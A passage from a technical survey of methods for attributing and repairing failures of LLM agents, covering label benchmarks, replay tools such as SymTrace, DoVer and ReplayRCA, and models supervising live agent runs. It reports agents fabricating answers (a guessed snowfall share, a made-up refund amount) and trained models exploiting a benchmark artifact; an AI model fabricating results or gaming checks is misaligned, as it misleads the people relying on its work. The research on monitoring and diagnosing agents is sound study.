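All of these scores depend on labels that allow only one correct answer, even though a run often has several candidates. In TRAIL, another set of annotated transcripts, 81.1% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, and the average is about four. A second agent that picks a different but defensible step gets no credit. The discussion of SymTrace returns to annotator agreement, for SymFail.

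A more damaging objection is that a method can score well without reading the transcript. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on three parts of SILENT-Bench, their own collection of runs in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. That range does not apply to Who&When.

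The reason is how SILENT-Bench defines the decisive step. An action that makes the goal unreachable, such as a wrong change to a booking database, is the decisive step. But most of the failing agents gave up while the goal was still reachable. No single step ruined these runs, so by convention SILENT-Bench labels the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step.

In the invented run, the agent's edit to `discount.py` did no lasting harm, and the agent could have fixed `cart.py` at any time. The SILENT-Bench convention would therefore put the label at step 4, the last time the agent used a tool, while the Who&When definition would put it at step 2. A second agent that answered "step 2" would be marked right on Who&When and wrong on SILENT-Bench.

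Something similar happened to the models Naagarajan and Streif tested. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause and scored below the last-step rule on the parts of SILENT-Bench where most agents gave up. Mistral Small, an open model, scored 41% on one airline set, in large part because it misunderstood the question. When the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, it scored 85%, just short of the last-step rule's 88%.

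Naagarajan and Streif could verify a point of no return in only 66 of 596 failures by the main agent they studied. When they scored only failures with a verified point of no return, the last-step rule's accuracy fell to nearly the level of chance. The 67–96% range therefore reflects a labelling convention and doesn't show that agents usually go wrong at the end.

On Who&When, fixed-position rules are much less accurate. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of the CaptainAgent runs, and always naming the last is right in 12% of the Magentic-One runs. Even so, 12% is better than GPT-4o's best result with the three original reading methods, which was 8.8%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the best fixed-position rule's accuracy from a method's accuracy. That would leave FALAT's best results at 30 points on the CaptainAgent runs and 17 on the Magentic-One runs, so it is clearly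 doing more than guessing a position.

Another shortcut is to always name the longest step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried this as a check on SOAP, and it was right in about 19% of the runs in both sets. On the Magentic-One runs, that beats CHIEF's best result and cuts FALAT's lead over a simple rule from about 17 points to about 10. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but a method that can't clearly beat this rule hasn't been shown to diagnose the failure.

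Newer benchmarks can make this problem worse. Researchers often create failures by inserting an error into a run, so they know for certain which step is wrong without paying experts to label it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the insertion can leave traces. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, includes 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. In nearly all of them, the steps generated when the run resumes after the inserted error contain no reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning correctly identifies the error in 310 of the 311 runs.

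Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. Two small Qwen models scored at least 99.7% after training, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without that training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error. The smaller trained model's score fell by 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger one's fell by 31 or 36. GPT-4.1's fell by about four. The larger model still scored higher than GPT-4.1. But a developer who chose the smaller one for its original score would have a debugger that almost always named the wrong step.

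Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A simple classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1, at 82 correct out of 163. The classifier did better on the inserted errors, but on the natural failures it was right only 20.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. Developers usually need to debug natural failures, so the score on those is more useful, though AFTraj's test set has only 55 of them. Rerunning the agent from the suspected step, as ReplayRCA does, is a way to check a diagnosis without a label.

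## Replaying a failed run from a chosen step: SymTrace

Rerunning an agent from a suspected step looks like a direct test of a diagnosis, since a correct fix should turn the failure into a success. But agents often succeed on a second try with no fix at all. In the Matplotlib repair described earlier, nine of 32 unchanged continuations from step 5 succeeded. Suppose a second agent forks that run at step 5, adds a useless hint and tries three times. The chance of at least one success is still

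1 − (23/32)³ ≈ 63%

A single run can't show how much the hint helped, though a developer who saw that success would probably credit the hint. The hint's effect is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the success rate from the chosen step with the hint and p₀ is the rate from the same step without it.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable whole runs can be. They took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems and ran each task three more times with the same settings. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed. Some failures are normal, because a set of successful runs includes some that succeeded by luck. Similarly, a set of failed runs will include some that failed by chance.

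A rerun can also produce an accepted answer without fixing the original failure. One task asked how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents never obtained the weather records. In a rerun they still lacked them, so they answered 30% and admitted relying on general historical patterns, and the benchmark's checker accepted the answer.

### Rebuilding the run up to the chosen step

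Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to hold everything before a chosen step fixed and let only the rest vary. It first records the original run:

1. SymTrace intercepts each request to a model and each tool call, and stores it with the reply.
2. It builds a graph of how these events depend on one another. It also stores the order in which they happened, because agents working in parallel could have acted in several orders that fit the same graph.
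3. It saves everything in one bundle, S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩. Here T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the settings, G the graph, O the order of events, and R the stored requests and replies.

To replay the run, SymTrace starts the same multi-agent system again from the beginning:

1. When the system calls a model or a tool, SymTrace holds the call and compares it with the next stored request. The position and the content must both match.
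2. If they match, SymTrace returns the stored reply and the system carries on. If they don't, the replay stops at once.
3. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds a repair instruction to the request and sends it to the live model. Every later model and tool call is live too.

SymTrace restarts the system's own program because the transcript may not show the program's internal state, such as which agent acts next. If the program is deterministic, the same replies lead it back to the same state.

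The stored replies restore what the agents saw without repeating their effects on the outside world. Suppose a developer replays the invented run up to step 4. SymTrace returns the stored confirmation that `discount.py` was saved, but the file on disk is unchanged. When the tests run live, the warning about the outdated function reappears, and the agent's history doesn't explain why.

Luan and colleagues acknowledge this. If later steps depend on such a change, the developer has to make it again in a reset environment or restore a checkpoint that includes it. They didn't exclude failures with this kind of dependence from their experiments, and 70 of the 200 tasks required the agents to change something on a website.

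### The failures and their labels

Of the 200 tasks, 167 came from WebArena-Verified Hard, a collection of difficult web tasks, and 33 came from AssistantBench. Luan and colleagues ran each task once on each of three multi-agent systems. In AG2 the agents work through conversation, in CrewAI they have set roles in a workflow, and in Magentic-One a central agent directs the others. The SymFail dataset consists of the 536 runs that failed, out of 600.

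Three annotators independently marked the earliest step where an error was fixable and connected to the failure. They also chose from four symptoms: breaking a constraint of the task, repeating work without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and acting inconsistently with a plan or a result. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and set the final label.

All three annotators picked the same step in 73.88% of the runs, and at least two did in 95.90%. They agreed less about what was wrong. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for the main symptom. All three gave the same complete label, covering the step and every symptom, in only 39.18% of the runs. In 100 runs, the fourth annotator's complete label matched none of the original three.

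The agreement on steps looks high compared with Who&When, whose experts doubted 15% to 30% of their own labels, but many SymFail runs seem to be short, which leaves fewer steps to disagree about. Three of the four worked examples list their recorded API interactions, which number one, three and three.

The examples also raise doubts about whether some of the tasks could be solved. In one, an agent tried to open `__SHOPPING__`, a placeholder for the shop's real address, and made up a refund amount when it couldn't reach the shop. A better decision would not have given it access to the orders. Another example mentions a similar placeholder for the shop's administration page. It is unclear how many of the 462 WebArena failures have this problem, but a repair method can solve those only by guessing.

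### Does the failure come back?

To study a failure, a developer first has to reproduce it. Luan and colleagues compared three full reruns of each task with three replays that resumed at the step the annotators had marked. Neither method included repair advice. A language model judged whether each new run failed in the same way as the original.

Replays reproduced the same failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. All three attempts reproduced it in 52.43% of cases with replays and 41.42% with reruns.

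The advantage was larger when replay reused more history. Replay improved the reproduction rate by 9.8 points in the 71% of cases where it reused only two or three recorded events, and by 25.7 points where it reused nine or more. This suggests that replay would help more on long runs, although SymFail has few of them.

An audit of 72 of the judge's verdicts found five wrong and three uncertain. In all five errors, the judge missed a genuine reproduction, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher.

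### One targeted change against three reruns

For the repair experiment, Luan and colleagues built a method that finds the step to resume from without the annotators' labels. Fixed rules check each step for the four symptoms. If a rule flags one, a language model confirms or rejects it, and a formula turns the evidence into a suspicion score. SymTrace resumes from the first step that scores at least 0.50, with an instruction that names the symptom and quotes the evidence for it.

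| What the system tried | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun with no advice | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the old answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with a critic's general advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the suspicious step, specific evidence | 1 | 20.15% |

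The targeted method repaired 108 failures and the plain reruns repaired 37. The targeted method came first on all three systems, although it had one attempt and the reruns had three. Both methods repaired only 14 of the same failures. The other 23 that the reruns repaired were ones the targeted change didn't fix, as one would expect if the reruns succeeded mainly by chance.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead over resuming from a random step, since both methods had one attempt. But the methods differed in both where they resumed and what they told the model, and Luan and colleagues say they can't separate these effects. To separate them, they could give general advice at the suspicious step and specific evidence at a random one. They could also resume from the suspicious step with no advice, which would supply p₀. ReplayRCA includes a paired control of this kind.

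The two feedback methods received only the failed run's final answer, not its transcript, so their poor results don't show that a second agent would give bad advice after reading the whole run.

Luan and colleagues captured 1,021 API calls across the reruns, but there were at least 1,534 attempts if every unrepaired failure got three. Either the call count is incomplete or some attempts ended before making a call. If some attempts made no call, the reruns would be a weaker baseline than they appear.

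All runs used one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, through a hosted service. Luan and colleagues could not confirm which exact version processed their requests. The large difference in repair rates is good evidence that a specific intervention helped this model on these tasks, but it doesn't show how much a better model would gain.

### Testing a suspected cause: DoVer

In SymFail, people marked the faulty step before anyone tried to repair it. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each diagnosis as a guess and tests it with reruns.

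Ma and colleagues first reviewed 29 Who&When runs and found the labels uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, more than one agent could share the blame. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so the labels may partly explain models' low scores on Who&When.

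DoVer splits a transcript wherever the agents make a new plan and calls each part a trial. For each trial, a model names a suspected step and writes an edit that should fix it. The edit changes either the overall plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. DoVer then restores a checkpoint from just before that step, applies the edit and runs the system live three times.

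The published Who&When transcripts didn't contain enough state to replay a run from a chosen step, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step. A developer who wants to test diagnoses this way has to set up checkpoints before a run fails.

DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs. If they did, the diagnosis is partly validated when those runs got clearly further through the task, and refuted when they didn't. All other results are inconclusive.

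| Tasks | Trials | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, mathematics problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

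One refuted diagnosis was that a run failed because a browsing agent did not find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. DoVer told the agent to open it, the agent did, and the run failed again. Ruling out this explanation may save a developer from spending time on it.

The inconclusive results often occurred because the agents lacked an ability they needed. In one case DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

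DoVer's test is too weak to justify the word "validated", because it compares the edited runs with the original failure and doesn't require unedited continuations from the same checkpoint. At the Matplotlib success rate of nine in 32, a useless edit would succeed in at least two of three runs about 19% of the time. The rate for DoVer's tasks may well be lower, but it is unknown without a control. An edit can also succeed because it supplies a better plan, whether or not the suspected step caused the failure. DoVer can also label a correct diagnosis "refuted" if the edit is a poor remedy.

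Ma and colleagues also tried two self-correction methods on the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. Both methods criticised the finished run and produced a new answer, but neither repaired any of the runs. They conclude that it is better to intervene where the mistake happened. However, the comparison favours DoVer because DoVer had roughly a dozen chances at each failed run (about four trials, with three continuations each).

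### A control for stuck coding runs: TraceGraph

*TraceGraph* includes the control that DoVer lacks, a continuation from each saved state with no help. Two other continuations start from the same state, one at a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are) and one with a diagnosis note at the original temperature. The detector uses a library of situations that were common in earlier failed runs, and it fires when a coding agent is about to edit or submit something in a similar situation.

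The note is a template filled in with the agent's last command, the last error, the files involved and a general description of the trap. It also contains instructions to reread the failing test, find the smallest relevant piece of code, make one minimal change and discard any edit that the evidence doesn't support.

The experiment covered 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and three models. These are the shares of flagged runs that went on to resolve the issue:

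| Model | Flagged runs | No help | Higher temperature | Diagnosis note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 214 | 29.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 196 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 206 | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All three | 616 | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |

With no help, 40.4% of the stuck runs recovered (the first column of results), compared with 42.9% with the note, so the second figure alone would overstate the note's effect. The estimated effect is 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.5, so the note may have done nothing. The higher temperature added 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.9.

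Raising the temperature helped at least as much as the note, even though it provides no diagnosis, which makes it hard to attribute the recoveries to good advice. The note did best with Qwen, but each model had only about 200 flagged runs, so differences of this size could easily be noise. A template is also a weak form of diagnosis, and a second agent that had read the transcript closely might write something more useful.

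The note sometimes made the result worse. GLM-5.1 fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, both with no help and with the higher temperature. With the note, it focused on the one example it could see and wrote a fix that broke another case. Advice to make a narrow change is risky when the visible error is only part of the problem.

### Comparing one step with another

Repeating the same control at several steps can help a developer locate a cause, but redrawing one decision also redraws every decision after it, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*.

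In the invented run, step 1 was harmless because the agent only ran the tests. But restarting from step 1 also gives the agent another chance to choose the right file at step 2. Restarts from either step would therefore succeed about equally often, which would make the test run look as responsible for the failure as the wrong diagnosis.

Shah blames the latest step at which a new decision still clearly improves the outcome. After that step, the run is bound to fail. In the invented run, this rule might select step 4, since an agent that chose to run all twelve tests there would see the bug. Who&When's definition selects step 2. Both answers are useful, because Who&When's shows where the trouble started and Shah's shows how late a developer can still intervene.

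Some failures occur only when two mistakes combine. Shah handles these with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. In a synthetic example where two steps jointly caused the failure, the method assigned those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step a value near zero. Shah validated it only on synthetic cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

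### When a restored run is not the same run

These comparisons assume that the restored run starts in the same state the original run was in at the chosen step. One reason it may not is that programs draw random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and a snapshot can save all the files without saving the program's place in that sequence.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. When the researchers also saved the position in the random sequence, every restored run matched the original.

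A developer who compared the restored copies only with each other, or looked only at the final grades, would have missed the problem. The grades were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp complain that DoVer and similar methods don't report how closely their restored runs match the originals. But their own test followed a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much the differences would change an agent's behaviour.

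The model also adds randomness. Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, because the service processes requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding in its calculations. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) also warns that setting a random seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. SymTrace avoids this variation before the chosen step by reusing the recorded replies, but replies after that step can still vary.

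Hidden state, such as that of a random number generator, is harder to notice. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code without a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed outputs, the database changes and the test verdict. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did.

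Most of that gap of 26 came from text about when login tokens expire. When only the databases and verdicts had to match, the gap shrank to four. Those four had the same printed outputs and verdicts under both settings but different data in the phone app's database, which the transcript alone would not have revealed.

Two restored copies of a run can match on every check and still differ. Liu and Lu restored one run in both ways and got the same outputs, database contents and verdict. They then sent each copy the same request for a password reset code. Both returned the same response, but the apps stored different data because their random generators were in different states. The difference disappeared when Liu and Lu aligned the generators.

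A second test on this run showed a more practical difference. The agent had logged in 20 times. One copy held 20 different login tokens, while the other had received the same token every time. Liu and Lu logged out with the latest token and then tried the first one. It still worked in the copy with 20 tokens, where they used it to add a playlist, but the app refused it in the other copy. A second agent could receive the same visible history in both cases, yet its next action might work in only one of them.

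Liu and Lu say this doesn't refute SymTrace, which might have detected the different tokens when it compared requests. They studied an old version of one environment and didn't measure whether such differences affect whether a repair succeeds.

They also disconnected the environment from the network, so their results don't cover outside services, which a developer usually can't restore. In one SymFail case, the original run received a page from Wikipedia, but the replay got an error for sending too many requests. Stored replies help only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore recommends deciding in advance what to do when an agent makes a call that has no stored reply.

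*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks recorded tool outputs, database values and file or state hashes before the model acts. If a later replay of the finished run diverges, for example on a command that uses the network, the benchmark treats any outcome that depends on the difference as unverified.

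## Diagnosis after a failure compared with intervention during the run: ReplayRCA

DoVer tested its diagnoses without a control, and SymTrace could not separate the effect of choosing a step from the effect of the advice it gave at that step. *ReplayRCA*, an October 2026 preprint by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, adds a control and removes the advice. The second agent reads a failed run and changes one action, and its score is how much more often the first agent then succeeds. Canale and Soulis also let some of the same models supervise a run and step in while it is under way, to test whether a model that diagnoses failures well can also prevent them.

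### One changed action

The test after a failure works like this:

1. The second agent reads the whole transcript, along with the first agent's task, instructions and tools. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. It names a step t and one replacement action a′, such as opening a document or refunding a different amount.
3. The software restores the environment to its state just before step t, carries out a′ and shows the first agent the result. The first agent then continues on its own. This happens five times.
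4. The software restores the same state five more times but repeats the original action aₜ. These five continuations are the placebo.

Let Y be 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

causal repair = ⅕ Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − ⅕ Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where each sum runs over five continuations. If four succeed after the change and one succeeds in the placebo, the causal repair is 80% − 20% = +60 points.

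This is nearly the difference p₁ − p₀ from the discussion of SymTrace, except that the placebo repeats the original action at step t, so the first agent gets no second chance at that decision. At the last step the placebo always fails, because repeating the final action reproduces the failed result. Suppose a second agent changes step 5 of the invented run so that the first agent runs all twelve tests instead of claiming success. The second agent gets full credit for any repair that follows, although the first agent might have run those tests itself if it had chosen again. Causal repair can therefore overstate how much a diagnosis helped, especially when the diagnosis names a late step.

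The second agent can't send advice. The software discards any reasons the second agent attaches to an action and shortens the text of e-mails and searches. If the first agent overlooked a policy, the second agent has to make the first agent open it.

Canale and Soulis also ran a test without any diagnosis. They picked a random step in each failed run, repeated the original action and let the first agent continue, which succeeded 27.7% of the time. The placebo does the same thing and succeeds about as often, so the causal repair was −0.6 points, which is zero apart from sampling noise.

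Agents also recover without help in other settings. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them on their own.

### The simulated office

The failed runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop. An agent has to compensate customers for late deliveries, apply a product recall or record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy beside the current one, two customers with the same name, or a memo that looks unimportant but changes the promised delivery dates. At the hardest level, some of the information appears only in images, including QR codes and handwritten forms. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent for refunds, so no model has to judge the result.

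OpsWorld is well suited to replay because its entire state is one data structure and a tool always returns the same result from the same state. Before each intervention, the software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. Liu and Lu found that outputs in AppWorld can match even when the underlying states differ. This is much less likely in OpsWorld because nothing outside the data structure affects its tools.

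The first agents were four small models with reasoning switched off. To exclude failures due to bad luck, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five continuations from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

In these runs, the first agents recovered in 3.5% of continuations from the first irreversible action, compared with 27.7% from random steps. Many of the random steps probably came earlier, when the first agent still had more decisions to make. Some runs may also have passed the filter by chance, since five continuations are a small sample.

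### A late-delivery refund

In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued refunds at steps 39 to 42, the last for €2.66, then e-mailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The only error the checker reported was a missing or incomplete e-mail, so the refunds were correct.

Thirteen models diagnosed the failure:

| Second agents | Change | Successes after the change | Successes in the placebo | Causal repair |
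|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Astra and five others | Step 43: send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | Step 43: send a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: open an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: open a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

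Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second agent, changed a correct refund into an overpayment that the first agent could not undo, so the run was bound to fail. In the placebo, the first agent issued the correct €2.66 again and completed the task in three of five continuations, so the run had a fair chance of recovering without the second agent's change.

Without the placebo, this answer would look merely useless, because the original run had failed anyway.

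The placebo did worse at step 43 than at step 42, probably because it repeated the inadequate e-mail, after which the first agent usually finished without sending another. It did worst at step 34, when the agent still had to work out the refunds and could get them wrong.

Five continuations are too few to settle most individual cases. If three successes were distributed at random across two sets of five continuations, all three would fall in the same set one time in six. Here the wrong refund explains the result, but a similar gap in another run could be chance.

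### Results after a failure

These are the scores of seven of the 13 models on all 62 failures. The last column shows how often each model chose the step that the other models chose most often.

| Second agent | Causal repair | Chose the others' favourite step |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 87% |
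| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 68% |

All 13 models repaired many runs that the first agents would rarely have fixed alone. The order of the models is much less certain. Grok 4.7's 95% interval runs from +40 to +63, and none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models may still differ, since Canale and Soulis estimate that they would need about 84 failures for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two leading models.

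A model's average score is also more stable than its individual diagnoses. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed every run a second time, its overall score changed by 3.5 points, but it chose a different step in 26% of the runs, and its score on each run changed by 21 points on average. A developer with one failed run might therefore learn more from several diagnoses, each tested by replay, than from a single diagnosis by the top-ranked model.

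Output limits also affected the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash used up its token allowance on seven runs without answering, and these runs counted as zero. It averaged +53.1 on the runs it answered, which would have put it first.

The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, where they could use up the allowance before answering. With a larger allowance and the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, enough for fourth place. Canale and Soulis therefore call all the Claude scores lower bounds. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one Claude model, and extra reasoning doesn't help every model equally. GPT-6.1 Sol used about twelve times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at medium but gained only 4.5 points, which could be chance.

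A useful correction often just directed the first agent to evidence it had missed. In 17 of the 33 failures at the hardest level, the first agent never opened an image. Two of the second agents couldn't see images, but they still scored +42.4 and +39.4 at this level and ranked in the middle. They only had to work out that the first agent should open the image.

The limit of one action made other failures hard to repair. The average causal repair was +73.5 when the checker found a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail, but only +13.4 when it found three or more kinds of error. Five of the runs were never repaired by any model.

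### Does the choice of step matter?

Always naming the last step scores well on some label-based benchmarks. To see whether a similar rule would work here, Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last action of every run but let it choose the replacement. Its causal repair was +28.1, compared with +45.2 when it also chose which step to change. The 17.1-point difference has a 95% interval from 6 to 28, so choosing the step helped.

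But this doesn't test the blind shortcut, because GPT-6.1 Sol still read the whole transcript and chose an action to suit it. For example, if the first agent was about to finish without sending a required email, GPT-6.1 Sol could send it. That may be why it kept more than half of its score. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly because only one action was missing at the end.

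### Agreeing on a step without repairing the run

A label-based benchmark could treat the step that most models choose as the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra would rank first on such a benchmark, because it chose the other models' most common choice in 87% of the runs, but it ranked eighth by causal repair. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked fourth by causal repair but eleventh by agreement with the other models.

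One reason is that changes at different steps can help. In the refund example, nine models changed the e-mail at step 43. Claude Fable 5.1 made a change at step 34 that also helped, but a benchmark that accepted only the step 43 change would mark it wrong.

Another reason is that identifying a step doesn't determine what to do there. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both chose step 34 and opened an order, but they opened different orders. The first agent succeeded three times after one change and once after the other.

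Agreement between models is still useful evidence. Causal repair averaged +48.1 when a model chose the step that the other models chose most often, compared with +30.5 when it chose another step. The runs differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that agreement causes better repairs, but a developer deciding which diagnosis to test first could reasonably start with the most common one.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of the mismatch is noise. When Canale and Soulis ranked the models separately on two random halves of the runs, the causal repair rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.47.

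### Supervising a run in progress

In the live test, the second agent supervises a run without knowing whether it will fail. Before each irreversible action by the first agent, such as issuing a refund, sending an e-mail or declaring the task complete, the supervisor sees the transcript so far and the proposed action. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it can replace only one action per run.

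The runs were recordings, so every supervisor saw the same steps until it intervened. After that, the first agent continued live. The 87 runs were the 62 failures and 25 successful runs, and the supervisor had an average of 17 opportunities to intervene per run.

The net score is the average causal repair minus an interruption penalty of five points for each intervention. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the run scores zero.

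| Supervisor | Net score | Causal repair on failing runs | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

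All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so their scores differ mainly because some interventions worked better than others. The supervisors' ranking stayed the same whether Canale and Soulis set the interruption penalty to zero, ten or twenty points.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, did well, which suggests that supervision may not need an expensive model. However, it used about 8,700 tokens per decision, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It was also the first agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it may have been unusually good at anticipating how that agent would respond, but the experiment doesn't test this.

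Recognising which model had produced a run was another possible shortcut for supervisors, because Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures. If supervisors had relied on Qwen's style, they should have raised more false alarms on other models' successful runs than on Qwen's. Canale and Soulis added six more successful runs by other models and found the opposite. Supervisors raised false alarms in 8% of reviews of other models' successes and 18% of reviews of Qwen's.

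### When false alarms do harm

False alarms barely affected the successful runs in this test. But Canale and Soulis had selected runs that succeeded in at least four of five continuations, and an interruption might cause a less reliable run to fail.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for when intervention helps. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without help, r the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

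change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention helps only if p, the share of runs that would fail without it, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the average benefit of intervening in a run that would fail and d is the average harm of intervening in one that would succeed. In the live test, 71% of the runs were failures and false alarms did almost no damage, so the conditions favoured intervention.

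Vasudev and colleagues found conditions much less favourable to intervention. They trained a small model to predict failure, and it distinguished failing runs from successful ones well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that MiniMax-M2.1 answered correctly 64% of the time without help, these interventions lowered its success rate by at least 25 percentage points. Interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once, caused nearly all of this harm.

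In a household simulation, another agent failed about 89% of the time. A pilot test there found that intervention turned about 12% of failing runs into successes, but turned about 56% of successful runs into failures. At those rates, intervention should help if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. In the full test, it raised the success rate by up to 2.8 points.

These interventions show that predicting a failure correctly isn't enough to prevent it. But they were cruder than choosing a specific replacement action, so the OpsWorld supervisors wouldn't necessarily do similar damage.

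The proportion of failing runs also affects what share of interventions are unnecessary. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 32% of the successful runs. If only 5% of a company's runs were going to fail and GPT-6 Luna intervened at the same rates, about 86% of its interventions would be unnecessary.

### Does good diagnosis predict good supervision?

Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures. These scores leave out the interruption cost:

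| Model | After the failure | During the run | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is significant, and it remains significant after correction for the four comparisons. Canale and Soulis conclude that skill at diagnosis can be a poor predictor of skill at supervision.

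Some loss is unsurprising, because a supervisor can't see how the run ends and isn't told that it will fail. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores live and after-the-fact auditing separately because the available evidence differs. GPT-6.1 Sol's large loss still needs explaining, since the other three models showed no clear loss.

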